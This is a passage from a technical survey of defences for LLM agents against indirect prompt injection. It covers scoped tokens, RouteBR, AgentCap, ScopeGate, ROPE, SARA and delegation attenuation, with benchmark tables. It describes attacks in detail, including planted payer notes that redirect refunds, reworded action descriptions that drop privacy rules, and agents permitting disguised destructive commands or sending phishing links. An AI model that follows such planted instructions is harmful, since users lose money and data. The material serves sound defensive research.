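|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 595 of 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 484 of 522 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 491 of 629 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 83 of 154 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 113 of 113 |

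With the scoped token, the service executed no requests outside the task after the model had read the planted text, and it refused none that the task permitted. Even with the broad token, 405 of the 2,054 requests outside the task failed, so crediting every failed attack to the scoped token would overstate its effect.

The zero follows almost directly from the design, because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for every task and the attacks called for actions or resources outside them. The result shows that the enforcement code worked, but not how often a real system would work out the right permissions. A next step counts as safe if the model made a permitted call or stopped calling tools, so the table does not show how many users got a correct answer.

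Two further versions of the scoped token added a cryptographic proof of who was sending it and an external policy engine. Neither could improve on the scoped token's result, which was already zero. Proof of the sender protects against a thief who copies the token, but it doesn't stop a hijacked handler, because the handler is the legitimate sender.

Hagverdiyev also ran six tasks from AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with scoped permissions. The agent completed the user's task in only 5 of the runs with broad permissions and 6 of those with scoped permissions, too few to judge how scoping affects useful work.

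### Ordered rules after the model's proposal

RouteBR puts a similar check between a customer's message and the service that answers it. Cao, Mao and colleagues (*Route Before Response*, 2026) built it for customer service at a financial institution. A model reads the request and the conversation, then proposes one of five actions and an object, such as an investment fund. The model isn't given the rules or the current state, which includes whether the customer has proved her identity and whether she has permission for protected operations.

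Code first checks that the action and the object are on closed lists. If the output is malformed, the model gets one chance to correct its format. The code then applies the operator's highest-priority rule that matches the action and the state. It either dispatches the request to a service or stops in one of four ways, such as asking a question or rejecting the request.

The model may list alternative actions, but the software never runs them. If it did, a customer who lacked permission for a protected operation might be sent to the advisory service only because the rules allowed access to it. In the algorithm above, trying a second handler could not add authority beyond the user's rights and the grant. RouteBR has no task grant, so the restriction on running alternatives is more important there.

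Cao and colleagues compared RouteBR with a model that received the same rules and state in its prompt and decided the outcome itself, and a model that received the state without the rules. They used 200 ordinary cases and 40 pairs. The two cases in each pair contained the same request but differed in one fact about the state, so that one should go ahead and the other should stop.

| System | Correct outcome in ordinary cases | Pairs with both cases correct | Wrongly dispatched |
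|---|---|---|---|
| RouteBR | 97.5% | 37 of 40 | 0 of 166 |
| Model with the rules | 95.5% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 166 |
| Model without the rules | 41.0% | 4 of 40 | 127 of 166 |

The model without the rules picked the right action 94.0% of the time, so its poor result came mainly from failing to stop. To test the code's contribution, Cao and colleagues switched off RouteBR's check on the state. RouteBR then dispatched all 40 paired cases that should have stopped. This was inevitable because nothing else in RouteBR reads the state, but it confirms that choosing the right action does not by itself prevent dispatches that should be stopped.

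The model with the rules did about as well as RouteBR, and the difference on ordinary cases was not statistically significant. But none of the cases contained an injection attack. An attacker's text can influence a model that decides the outcome, whereas RouteBR's code computes the decision from the proposed action and the recorded state. Engineers can also replay that decision later and find the rule that produced it.

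An attacker could still steer the proposal towards an action that the rules allow. RouteBR's last rule also permits any action that no earlier rule has stopped. If someone at the institution adds a service and forgets to write its restrictions, RouteBR will dispatch requests to it. Saltzer and Schroeder instead recommend denying access unless a rule grants it.

### Choosing the rules by text similarity

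RouteBR's rules match exact values, such as whether a permission is true or false. Large organisations have many policies written only in prose, and someone has to decide which ones apply to an action. In *Which Rules Matter Now?*, Nguy (2026) proposes selecting them by similarity of meaning.

Software computes an embedding for each passage in a body of rules, such as the privacy policy, and scales it to length 1. It averages these and scales the result to length 1 again, giving a single vector cⱼ for rule set j. It treats a description x of the proposed action the same way, giving a vector a. The similarity score is

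sⱼ(x) = a · cⱼ

and every rule set with a score of at least τ, a threshold fixed in advance, goes to whoever has the authority to apply it.

In Nguy's illustration, an employee wants to send two weeks of support transcripts to a new AI vendor. The procurement, privacy, security and AI governance rules pass the threshold, but the rules on keeping records don't, because the employee doesn't mention temporary copies or deletion. Averaging can also hide a rare exception among more common language. Nguy presents these problems as predictions to test and has published no measurements of how often they occur.

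Choosing rules this way is itself a routing decision, and it can change permissions. Let J(x) be the rule sets that the software selects for a description x, and let Permitⱼ be what rule set j allows. If an action must satisfy all the selected rules, then

Allowed(x) = ⋂ Permitⱼ, over every j in J(x)

Leaving out a rule set can only make this intersection larger. If an agent writes x after reading text planted by an attacker, the attacker may be able to make x describe an export of customer records as sharing test data, which would keep the privacy rules out of the review.

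Nguy specifies that an empty result never counts as permission, which prevents the worst outcome. A partial result is more dangerous than an empty one because the review goes ahead and looks normal. An operator can reduce the risk by attaching mandatory rules to each action's identifier in code and using similarity only to add further rules. An attacker who manipulates the description can then cause unnecessary reviews but cannot remove a mandatory rule.

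### A signed token for each call

AgentCap resolves permissions before every tool call. A wrapper around the tools sends each proposed call to a policy engine, which issues a signed token if the call passes seven checks. A gateway then verifies the token and forwards the call.

The engine first confirms that it has not suspended the agent and that the tool is in its catalogue. It checks the source of sensitive argument values, such as a payment's recipient. The agent must also have a high enough trust score, already hold any permissions the policy requires as prerequisites, and avoid forbidden combinations of permissions. In the banking policy, an agent must have permission to read the balance before it can send money, and the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and can be used only once.

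The remaining check is on the call's "intent", which for sending money must be either paying a bill or sending a payment. The model itself supplies the intent, so this check does not amount to a task grant. If the user asks for a summary of a bill and planted text leads the model to pay someone, the model can declare that it is paying a bill, and the check will pass. The field stops a token issued for one purpose from being reused for another, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that it is not a trusted statement of good behaviour.

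The intent field therefore cannot serve as a task grant. AgentCap uses the user's request when it checks where argument values came from, which gives it some of the protection of a grant. But the benchmark policies cover a whole domain, such as banking, and do not change with each request.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

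| Benchmark | Model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the task completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-5.4 used its default random sampling. The large drops in attack success are unlikely to be noise, but differences of about a point in task completion could be.

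The researchers wrote the policies from the tool definitions and the benchmarks' own tasks, then froze them before testing. An operator does not have a list of future requests to work from. Even with this advantage, the policies had gaps. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, and a check on tool calls cannot prevent that.

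The policies could also be too strict by accident. AgentCap includes a program that checks for conflicts between rules before deployment. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule prevented the agent from holding at the same time.

In AgentCap, each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score, and with the default settings, three in a row suspend the agent. Planted text that provokes three forbidden calls could therefore stop the agent's legitimate work, even though none of the calls goes through.

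### The cost in refused work

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures how often attacks succeed and work is refused as protections are added to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. One component plans an action, a policy gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The attacks were dangerous commands disguised with tricks such as alternative file names and indirect paths. The table covers the 117 attacks that could have run and 54 ordinary tasks.

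| Protection | Attack success | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Jing counts an attack as successful if the system permits it. It also counts a request for human approval as permission, on the cautious assumption that an agent working alone might approve the request itself.

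The last reduction came from the sandbox, which limits where programs can write, regardless of the gate's decision. It was also the only step that blocked ordinary work. Six of the 54 ordinary tasks failed because the gate allowed the agent to use both its workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. A system can avoid such mismatches by generating both layers' limits from the same set, as the algorithm does when it issues credentials directly from `allowed`.

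The 7.7% is a prediction from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran the commands that could test the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the model had predicted 3.0% for those 66 commands, and none of the ones it expected to succeed did. One of the five that succeeded deleted a file outside the workspace, on a different disk volume, with no sign of a refusal.

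Jing also gave three models a prompt that required approval before any dangerous action, with no gate behind it. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. These figures are higher because they count requests for approval as permission. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of all its decisions, including harmless ones. A person who answered those requests carefully could have stopped some of the attacks.

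The experiments also exposed faults in the approvals. An early version approved a description of an action without checking the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then replace the file. Another version accepted the same approval twice. Jing fixed these faults by tying each approval to the file's exact contents and cancelling it after one use. The credentials in the resolution algorithm need the same safeguards if they authorise an action that should happen only once, such as a refund.

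### Letting the router enforce permissions

Chen and colleagues propose that the router should enforce permissions itself. Their router is part of the vLLM Semantic Router project and, unlike the one on our support desk, picks which model and hardware should serve each language model request. They argue that only the router can identify the caller, see the tool call in the model's response, and stop the call before the tool runs.

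The router would read the caller's role from an access token and look up the role and tool in a table. It could refuse a forbidden call, or remove forbidden tools from the list before it reaches the model. LiteLLM, a gateway for model requests, already offers both methods. Chen and colleagues present the full design as a research direction and have not tested it.

They have good reason to want such a check, since every attack that involved unauthorised tool use succeeded in the tests on live agents that they cite. They attribute this to the lack of any enforcement between the model's decision and the tool. They also point out that OpenClaw's tool rules check only whether the sender is the owner, even though its gateway may have identified exactly who the sender is. A stranger and a trusted colleague therefore get the same tools.

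AgentCap's gateway also has the information needed to resolve permissions, since it can identify the agent and inspect the call. The gateway sits directly in front of the tool, whereas the model router receives only the model's request for a call, so a handler that holds its own payment key can bypass the router.

The proposed role table would also give an owner every tool and operation. The administrator whose agent reads a hostile invoice note would therefore be as exposed as before, unless a task grant limits that run. Chen and colleagues mention tokens tied to a task, which could set this limit.

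Some of their other suggestions would weaken the separation, such as letting the router learn to approve commands that people have usually approved, or giving callers with a good record access to more tools. An attacker could then behave well for a while to gain wider permissions. It is safer to use these records to restrict a caller further, within limits the operator has set.

One process can safely handle both selection and authorisation if the text that influences the selection can affect the permission decision only through that selection. In RouteBR, for example, one controller calls the model and applies the rules, but the rule code receives only a validated action, the recorded state and the rules themselves. An engineer can test such a system by rewording a request while keeping the proposal and the state the same, and checking that the permission decision does not change.

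The process must also keep the rules and signing keys out of reach of anything an attacker might control. This is much harder if the process runs the handlers' code or loads other people's plug-ins. In one of Jing's tests, run with the sandbox off, two attack commands reached the live installation through an administrative network path and deleted a protected file. A small support desk whose router only gets a handler's name from a hosted model can reasonably keep selection and authorisation in one program. If that program also runs handlers, the permission code and its keys belong in a separate service that the handlers cannot modify.

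## Checking each call after the handler has started

The permissions a system resolves when a handler starts usually name a kind of action, such as issuing a refund, but a permitted action can still do harm if its details are wrong. When our customer asks for her second March payment back, the task grant has to include a refund, so the billing handler starts with that permission. It then reads her invoices and the payer's note, where the payer has written that refunds now go to a new bank account. If the model copies that account into the refund call, the money goes to the attacker, even though the right handler performed a permitted action.

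*ToolFence* (2026) describes an attack in which the legitimate call and the malicious one use the same tool and the same amount, and only the recipient differs. Removing unneeded tools can't stop this attack, because the task needs the tool it uses. The system has to check the values in each call, and some of those values are unknown until the handler has started work.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

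Mellafe Zuvic uses the term capability gating for deciding which tools an agent can see. Per-call authorisation decides whether one call, with its particular values, may run for this user in this session. Many systems also check calls against a schema, which specifies a tool's arguments and their types. A schema can reject a malformed account number, but an attacker's account number will pass if it is correctly formatted.

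His audit, published in June 2026, followed a tool call through specific versions of the three frameworks' code, from the model's output to the running of the tool. In LangChain, the model's output becomes a record containing a tool name and an input. The software looks up the name in a dictionary of available tools and runs the matching tool with that input. LangGraph does a similar lookup. The code usually validates the input's shape first, but it doesn't then check the values against a policy before running the tool. Developers can attach callbacks to observe a call, but a callback's return value doesn't block it.

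LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes it the model's arguments. If the name doesn't exist, the model receives a "tool not found" message and no security alert goes out, so a hijacked model can guess tool names without anyone noticing.

Stripe's toolkit is the most sensitive of the three because it handles payments. An operator can limit the operations the toolkit offers and restrict the key it uses. Within those limits, the public code forwards whatever amount, currency, customer and redirect address the model supplies.

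Mellafe Zuvic presents these defaults as documented design choices, not vulnerabilities. A framework can't determine which bank accounts a merchant has verified, but it could block a payment tool from running until the developer supplies a policy for it.

To demonstrate the gap with running code, he wrote a fixed model output requesting a change to a merchant's payout account. He passed it to LangChain's normal dispatch, and the account changed in the mock payment system behind it. A companion test with LlamaIndex showed the same gap.

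Because he wrote the output himself, these tests show what the frameworks do with a bad call but not how often models produce one. To estimate that frequency, he cites his own benchmark of 27 models, in which planted text presents an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

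### Whether the defaults have changed

It is unclear whether any of the three frameworks has changed its defaults since the audit, but LangChain already offered ways to add a check. Its human-review feature pauses a tool call until a person decides what to do with it, but developers must add the feature to each agent and list the tools it covers. According to LangChain's *human in the loop*, developers can also supply a function that reads a call's arguments and either pauses the call or approves it automatically. Such a function could approve refunds to the original payment card and send all other refunds to a person.

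LangChain also lets developers put a wrapper around each tool call, where ordinary code could refuse the call. A wrapper may run the tool several times with modified arguments, so the check has to examine the final arguments each time. According to the Stripe toolkit's package page, the permissions on the restricted key determine which tools are available. That is still tool exposure, because a key that permits refunds doesn't specify which refunds are allowed.

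### Comparing values with the operator's lists

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's own implementation of the missing check. It contains no language model and sits between the agent and its tools, where it compares each proposed call with a policy that the operator wrote. Suppose planted text leads the model to propose this call:

```
update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)
```

ScopeGate applies four tests in order:

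1. The tool must appear in the policy. `update_payout_account` does, so the check continues.
2. Each argument that the policy restricts must have a value on the operator's list. The only account on the list is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refuses the call here.
3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key, which lets a service recognise a repeated request, trusted software must have supplied one.

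An error at any stage also leads to a refusal. This matters because an early version had a bug in the third test. It checked whether the amount was above the ceiling. Any such comparison with NaN ("not a number") is false, so the test let NaN through. The current version requires the amount to be inside the permitted range.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 handwritten attempts to get around it, using tricks such as lookalike letters and invisible characters, and none succeeded. He then had a model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, giving the model the reason for each refusal. All 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts failed, and the other 11 rounds produced 9 malformed calls and 2 harmless ones. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

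These tests mainly check for programming errors, since a correctly enforced list will always block an attacker's account that isn't on it. The sample is also small. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true bypass rate of about 10%. One person wrote both the control and the tests, and the payments were simulated.

A larger limitation is the kind of policy ScopeGate can express. The published algorithm tests each restricted argument separately, so it can't compare a refund with the charge it is meant to repay. It doesn't check arguments the operator forgot to restrict. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so a note that leads the model to refund five invoices can succeed if each refund is below the ceiling and has its own key.

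Fixed lists work best when the operator knows the acceptable values in advance, as with a merchant's verified payout account. They are less useful when the user asks an agent to reply to someone whose address appears only in an email.

### Rules about where a value may come from

For such tasks, *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of acceptable values with a rule about where the values may come from. AgentCap also checks the source of sensitive values, but ROPE adjusts its rules to each request.

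An operator first lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the arguments an attacker could use to cause harm, such as a payment's recipient. Each of these sensitive arguments gets a default rule. In the experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list and the researchers reviewed it.

A model reads each incoming request, along with the list and trusted facts about the user's account, such as her contacts. Ma and colleagues call this model a router, although it chooses rules rather than handlers. It identifies any sources the user named and replaces defaults that don't suit the task. It never reads tool outputs, and its rules stay fixed for the rest of the task.

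The rules draw on three trusted sources. The first is the user's request, together with the identity the platform holds for her. The second is content from a party she named and the platform has authenticated. The third is protected fields in her own records, such as her past order numbers.

| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| PROMPT | values in the request or the user's identity |
| SOURCED | the same, plus values from an authenticated source the user named |
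| RECORD | the same as PROMPT, plus values in the user's protected records |
| CONST | one value that the model takes from the request |
| ONEOF | any value in a set that the model takes from the request |
| EXPLICIT | none, unless the model replaces the rule with a specific target |
| DEST | any file path outside credential and system folders |
| FREE | any value |

EXPLICIT is the default for irreversible actions such as deleting a code repository. FREE is for values that the request leaves open, such as the wording of an email.

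Let π(f, p) be the rule for argument p of tool f, and let xₚ be the value the agent proposes. At step t, ordinary code allows the call only if

xₚ ∈ Admₜ(π(f, p)), for every sensitive argument p of f

Here Admₜ is the set of values that a rule accepts, given the trusted text the agent has read by step t. The rule stays the same, but the set can grow as the agent reads more of it. The agent can therefore use an address it finds while working without having planned for it, whereas CaMeL has to write a program before it sees any data.

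A separate piece of code labels each piece of text with the tool that returned it and the platform's record of who wrote it. It labels an email with its verified sender. It treats a web page or the body of a file as one untrusted block, even if the user mentioned it, unless the system can verify who wrote all of it. The code never interprets the text, so a planted claim that the text comes from the user's bank does not affect the label.

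The code also requires a value to appear whole in trusted text. If a trusted email mentions `notevil.com`, an attacker can't use it to justify a call to `evil.com`.

### An accepted call and a refused one

In one test, a user asks the agent to download a document that Lily linked in an email, summarise it, and email her the summary. The rule-setting model names Lily and the shared drive as sources. After reading her email and the document, the agent proposes to send the summary to `lily.white@gmail.com`. The recipient argument has the SOURCED rule, and the address appears in content from a named source, so the code allows the call. If another sender in the inbox asked for a copy, the code would reject that sender's address, because the user never named them.

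DRIFT, a defence that checks actions against a plan based on the request, failed this task because it had guessed that Lily's address was `lily@domain.com` and blocked the agent from using the real one.

ROPE fails on a different kind of request. A user asks the agent to get her bill from an electricity company's website and pay it. The agent downloads the bill and proposes paying 1,810 to the account printed on it. The code refuses the payment because the account number appears only in the body of the bill, which an attacker could have altered. The account was correct and there was no attack, but a number substituted by an attacker would have appeared in the same place.

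### What ROPE guarantees

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can never reach an argument under the PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD rule. The proof depends on three conditions:

- The platform's records of who wrote each piece of text are accurate.
- The user's protected records contain only trusted values when the code checks them.
- The list of sensitive tools and arguments is complete.

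The agent's own actions could break the second condition. If it copies an account number from a hostile bill into the user's saved payees, the number will be in a trusted record when the system checks a later payment. Ma and colleagues show that the condition still holds if every value written to such a record either comes from the platform or has passed a rule at least as strict as any rule that later relies on it.

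A second proof shows that, for a given proposed value, rewording untrusted text cannot change the code's decision, though it can still change which calls the agent attempts.

The guarantee covers where a value appears but not why the agent chose it. On our support desk, a RECORD rule could require the charge in a refund call to come from the customer's own billing records. The rule would block a refund of somebody else's charge, but it would allow all five refunds demanded in the payer's note.

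Trusting a named sender also means trusting what that sender passes on. If Lily forwards a stranger's email, the platform stamps the whole message as coming from Lily. The stranger's address would then seem to count as a value from Lily, unless the platform separated the forwarded part.

### ROPE's results on open-ended tasks

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan. The test had 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. An attack succeeds if it achieves that goal. They corrected the scoring of two AgentDyn attack goals that could count as successes even when the defence had blocked the attacker's action, and applied the correction to every system. These are some of the results for GPT-4o mini:

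| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ROPE completed 22 of the 60 tasks, six fewer than the undefended agent. With three other models, the attack success rate was 0.2% to 0.3%, and ROPE completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as the undefended agent. When a model repeatedly rewrote the attacks to defeat the defence, their success rate rose only slightly against ROPE, but against DRIFT it rose from 7.1% to 28.5% on one model.

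Much of ROPE's usefulness depends on the model that sets the rules. With the default rules alone, the agent completed 25.0% of tasks and no attack succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 raised completion to 36.7% by adapting the rules to each request. Opus loosened two rules, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and attack success rose to 5.8% with Gemini's rules.

An operator can prevent this by ignoring any change that makes a rule looser than its default. With this restriction, attack success fell to zero with every rule-setting model. But with the three weaker models, the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks, fewer than with the defaults alone. On these tasks, an operator without a strong model would have done better to keep the default rules.

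51 attacks got past ROPE across all the models tested on AgentDyn and the simpler AgentDojo tasks. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. Another 21 put harmful content in a message to a legitimate recipient. In one, the user asked the agent to send an article summary to her colleague Alice, and the agent also sent Alice a phishing link from the article. The remaining seven used a sensitive value that the user had left entirely to untrusted content.

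ROPE also commonly made the opposite error, refusing calls when no attack was present. Of the 96 tasks that failed after such a refusal, 83 needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written, such as the electricity company's account number.

### Separating what prompted an action from what permits it

ROPE doesn't record whether untrusted text led the agent to propose a call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system, SARA, that keeps this record but treats it as a separate question from authorisation. If O is a tool output and c is a call that the agent proposes after reading it, then

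Induced(c, O) ⇏ Permitted(c)

The crossed arrow means that the first statement does not imply the second. A call isn't forbidden just because untrusted text prompted it, either. Such text may settle a detail within the user's grant but can't extend the grant, as Zhou and Zhang also argue.

SARA first turns the user's request into a contract, much like a task grant, that lists the permitted operations, the people or objects they may affect, and any values the user stated. As each tool output arrives, a separate model call, the Action Probe, checks whether the text alone would prompt a particular action, without seeing the user's request. An email address in a contact list is ordinary data, but the same address in a request to forward a report is part of a suggested action. In the second case, SARA records the tool, the argument and the value.

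Once the probe has found any suggested action, SARA reviews every later call that has side effects. The call must satisfy three conditions:

- The action fits the contract.
- The objects it depends on come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
- Every argument has support from the request, from those earlier results, or from a default that adds no authority.

Suppose the billing handler reads the note with the new bank account. The probe records that account as a suggested recipient for a refund. The agent then looks the account up, and its number appears in the result of a successful, permitted call. If SARA treated every such result as support, the attacker's account would pass. But under a rule called No-History-Promotion, a value that first appeared in a suggested action can't gain support merely by appearing again. The customer never named the account, so the refund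 fails. The identifier of her duplicate charge came from an ordinary billing lookup, so it can still pass.

The researchers measured what each part contributes by removing it. These are the AgentDyn results for GPT-4o mini:

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.0% | 54.6% | 16.1% |
| Full SARA | 56.0% | 54.9% | 0.2% |
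| Without the Action Probe's record | 56.5% | 53.2% | 3.0% |
| Without the argument condition | 59.1% | 56.5% | 2.7% |
| Without No-History-Promotion | 56.3% | 54.6% | 0.8% |
| Without earlier results as support | 49.2% | 42.1% | 0.1% |

Attacks succeeded about 16 times as often against the version without the argument condition as against full SARA, even though that version still checked that each action fitted the contract and followed from earlier results. Checking the general purpose of a call therefore missed attacks that changed only a recipient or target. Accepting earlier results as support barely affected security, but without it the agent completed far fewer tasks under attack.

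SARA makes these decisions with a language model, so it offers no formal guarantee. On AgentDyn, it also more than doubled the amount of text that models had to process. Calls run without the full review until the Action Probe finds a suggested action, so an instruction that the probe misses can lead directly to a harmful call. The tests used four fixed styles of attack, so they don't show how well the probe would resist an attacker who keeps rewriting the note.

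An attacker could also give false data instead of an instruction. If the payer's note listed a false bank account under "payment details", the probe might treat it as ordinary data. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes attacks that work purely through false data.

SARA's attack success rate can't be compared directly with ROPE's. Both studies tested GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, but they used different numbers of tasks and different mixes of attacks. In one study, the undefended agent completed 65.0% of tasks and attacks on it succeeded 16.1% of the time. In the other, those figures were 46.7% and 49.6%. CaMeL completed 25.3% of tasks in the SARA study and none in the ROPE study. These gaps suggest that the set-up affects the results at least as much as the choice between the two defences.

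### What each check trusts and misses

| | ScopeGate | ROPE | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | the operator's lists and limits | the source of each sensitive value | the user's request and earlier permitted results |
| What makes the decision | code | code, with rules from a model that reads trusted text | a language model |
| What has to be reliable | the operator's policy | the platform's records of authorship, the list of sensitive arguments and the rule-setting model | the model's judgement of text an attacker may have written |
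| Example of a harmful call that can pass | several refunds below the ceiling | a refund of the wrong charge from the customer's own records | a payment to a false account presented as ordinary data |

ScopeGate requires the least from the rest of the system, so it is the easiest to add to an existing payment tool. But it has no record of where a call's content came from, and Surapani and colleagues want such decisions to use that record. ROPE also makes deterministic decisions, but it requires a platform that can identify who wrote each piece of text, and many tools return a single block with no author attached.

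Judging a call's purpose can help with the demand for five refunds. ROPE and ScopeGate could both accept all five. SARA's contract should cover only the duplicate charge, so its model could refuse the other four on that basis. But ordinary code can limit refunds more reliably, by recording that the task grant permits one refund and counting the calls.

None of the three checks can safely approve the electricity payment from the bill alone. ScopeGate can allow it only if the operator has already approved the company's account. SARA might allow it if the probe treats the account number as data, but it could then also allow a payment to a false number in the same place. The user could confirm the account against an earlier bill, or the electricity company could sign its bills so that software can verify who wrote them.

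No list or source rule can determine whether an email's wording is harmful, so a person or a model has to check it. *ToolFence* combines rules with a model to avoid a resource-intensive judgement on every call. As with choosing rules by similarity, the safest design lets the model refuse more calls but never overrule the code's refusals.

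## Passing work from one agent to another

A handler that can't finish a job may pass part of it to another agent. The handler's model usually picks the recipient, so the hand-over is a new routing decision. By then the model has often read untrusted content, so isolating the first router doesn't protect this choice.

The attacker can influence the request as well as the recipient, because the second agent works from a message that the first agent's model wrote. The second agent is unlikely to object to the request. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, language models implicitly trust output from upstream agents, and developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

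### Three rules for the receiver's authority

Suppose a customer asks the support desk, "Where can I find my invoices, and what does the last one say?" The help-article handler answers the first half and passes the second to the billing handler. The billing handler opens the invoice, reads the payer's note, and hands the conversation to the administration handler. These handoffs don't change any handler's row in the operator's permission table.

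Let hₖ be the kth agent in the chain and Eₖ its effective permissions. The receiver could work under its own authority, the sender's, or only what the two have in common:

- Own: Eₖ₊₁ = Table[hₖ₊₁]
- Sender's: Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ
- Intersection: Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ ∩ Table[hₖ₊₁]

| Agent | Own | Sender's | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help articles | read help articles | read help articles | read help articles |
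| Billing | read invoice, refund | read help articles | none |
| Administration | read any record, set role | read help articles | none |

The first rule fully restores the escalation, because the chain can use all five permissions even though no agent exceeds its own row of the table. A similar gap let ServiceNow's ticket-categorising agent get a restricted ticket copied, because the agent it recruited could update records.

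The sender's rule looks safe here only because the chain starts with the weakest agent. If the administration handler asked the help-article handler to explain a setting, the help-article handler would gain the power to set roles.

Intersection prevents escalation in both directions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states the rule for any number of parties: an agent may do only what is permitted by all the parties whose limits bind it, including each agent along the chain. But in our example, the billing handler can no longer read the invoice. Operators build specialists because their permissions differ, so intersecting those permissions will often leave nothing.

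The solution is to separate what an agent may use from what it may pass on. Let Dₖ be the authority that reaches agent k. The chain starts with the authority behind the request:

D₁ = Rights(user) ∩ Grant(q)

Dₖ₊₁ ⊆ Dₖ

Eₖ = Dₖ ∩ Table[hₖ]

For this customer, D₁ is {read help articles, read invoice}. The help-article handler can pass on the permission to read the invoice but can't use it. The billing handler can read the invoice but not issue a refund, and the administration handler gets no permissions. The result is the same if the user is an administrator, because the grant hasn't changed. If Dₖ stays equal to D₁ throughout, this is the calculation the resolution algorithm already makes at every hand-over.

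For this to work, each hand-over has to carry the user's identity and the grant in a form that no model can edit. *EAIR* (2026) tests this with an employee's assistant that can search only a public directory and has to ask a specialist that can read full personnel, financial or security records. The strictest control in the test refuses any hand-over without a trusted identity, so an operator who adds such a control but doesn't pass the identity along will block the specialist's work altogether.

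### Attenuation

The condition Dₖ₊₁ ⊆ Dₖ is attenuation. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao apply it to the signed tokens that AgentCap issues for individual tool calls. An agent that holds a token τ can create a child token τ′ for another agent only if τ′ ⊑ τ, which means

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls the token allows, e its expiry time, and d the number of times agents may still delegate it.

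Suppose a supervisor holds a token for one refund that expires in 30 seconds and has a depth of 2. It can give the billing handler a token for the same refund that expires in 20 seconds and has a depth of 1. The billing handler can delegate once more, with a depth of 0, which ends the chain. The relation is transitive, so the last token can't exceed the first in any respect.

AgentCap's policy must also specify which types of agent may delegate to which, and a delegated token works only within its session. When an agent presents a delegated token, the gateway traces it back to the original. It checks every signature, every reduction in authority and whether any token in the chain has been revoked, without relying on earlier checks. In scripted tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

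The relation compares each child with its parent but doesn't limit the total across several children. A supervisor with a token for one refund could give a one-refund token to each of two workers, so the gateway also needs a shared count. Because the child's action must equal the parent's, the supervisor must also hold the refund permission itself to delegate it. A supervisor that reads untrusted content could therefore misuse any permission it can delegate.

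The condition r′ = r also means that an agent can't turn a token for all invoices into a token for one. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible relation, in which the child's data labels, operations and destinations must each be a subset of the parent's. The child's purpose must fall within the parent's, and its remaining depth must be smaller. In the paper's example, an agent summarising a confidential contract delegates the formatting to a worker. One clause contains an instruction to send the contract's restrictive terms to an outside address. The worker's permission covers only replies to the user, so the software blocks the transmission.

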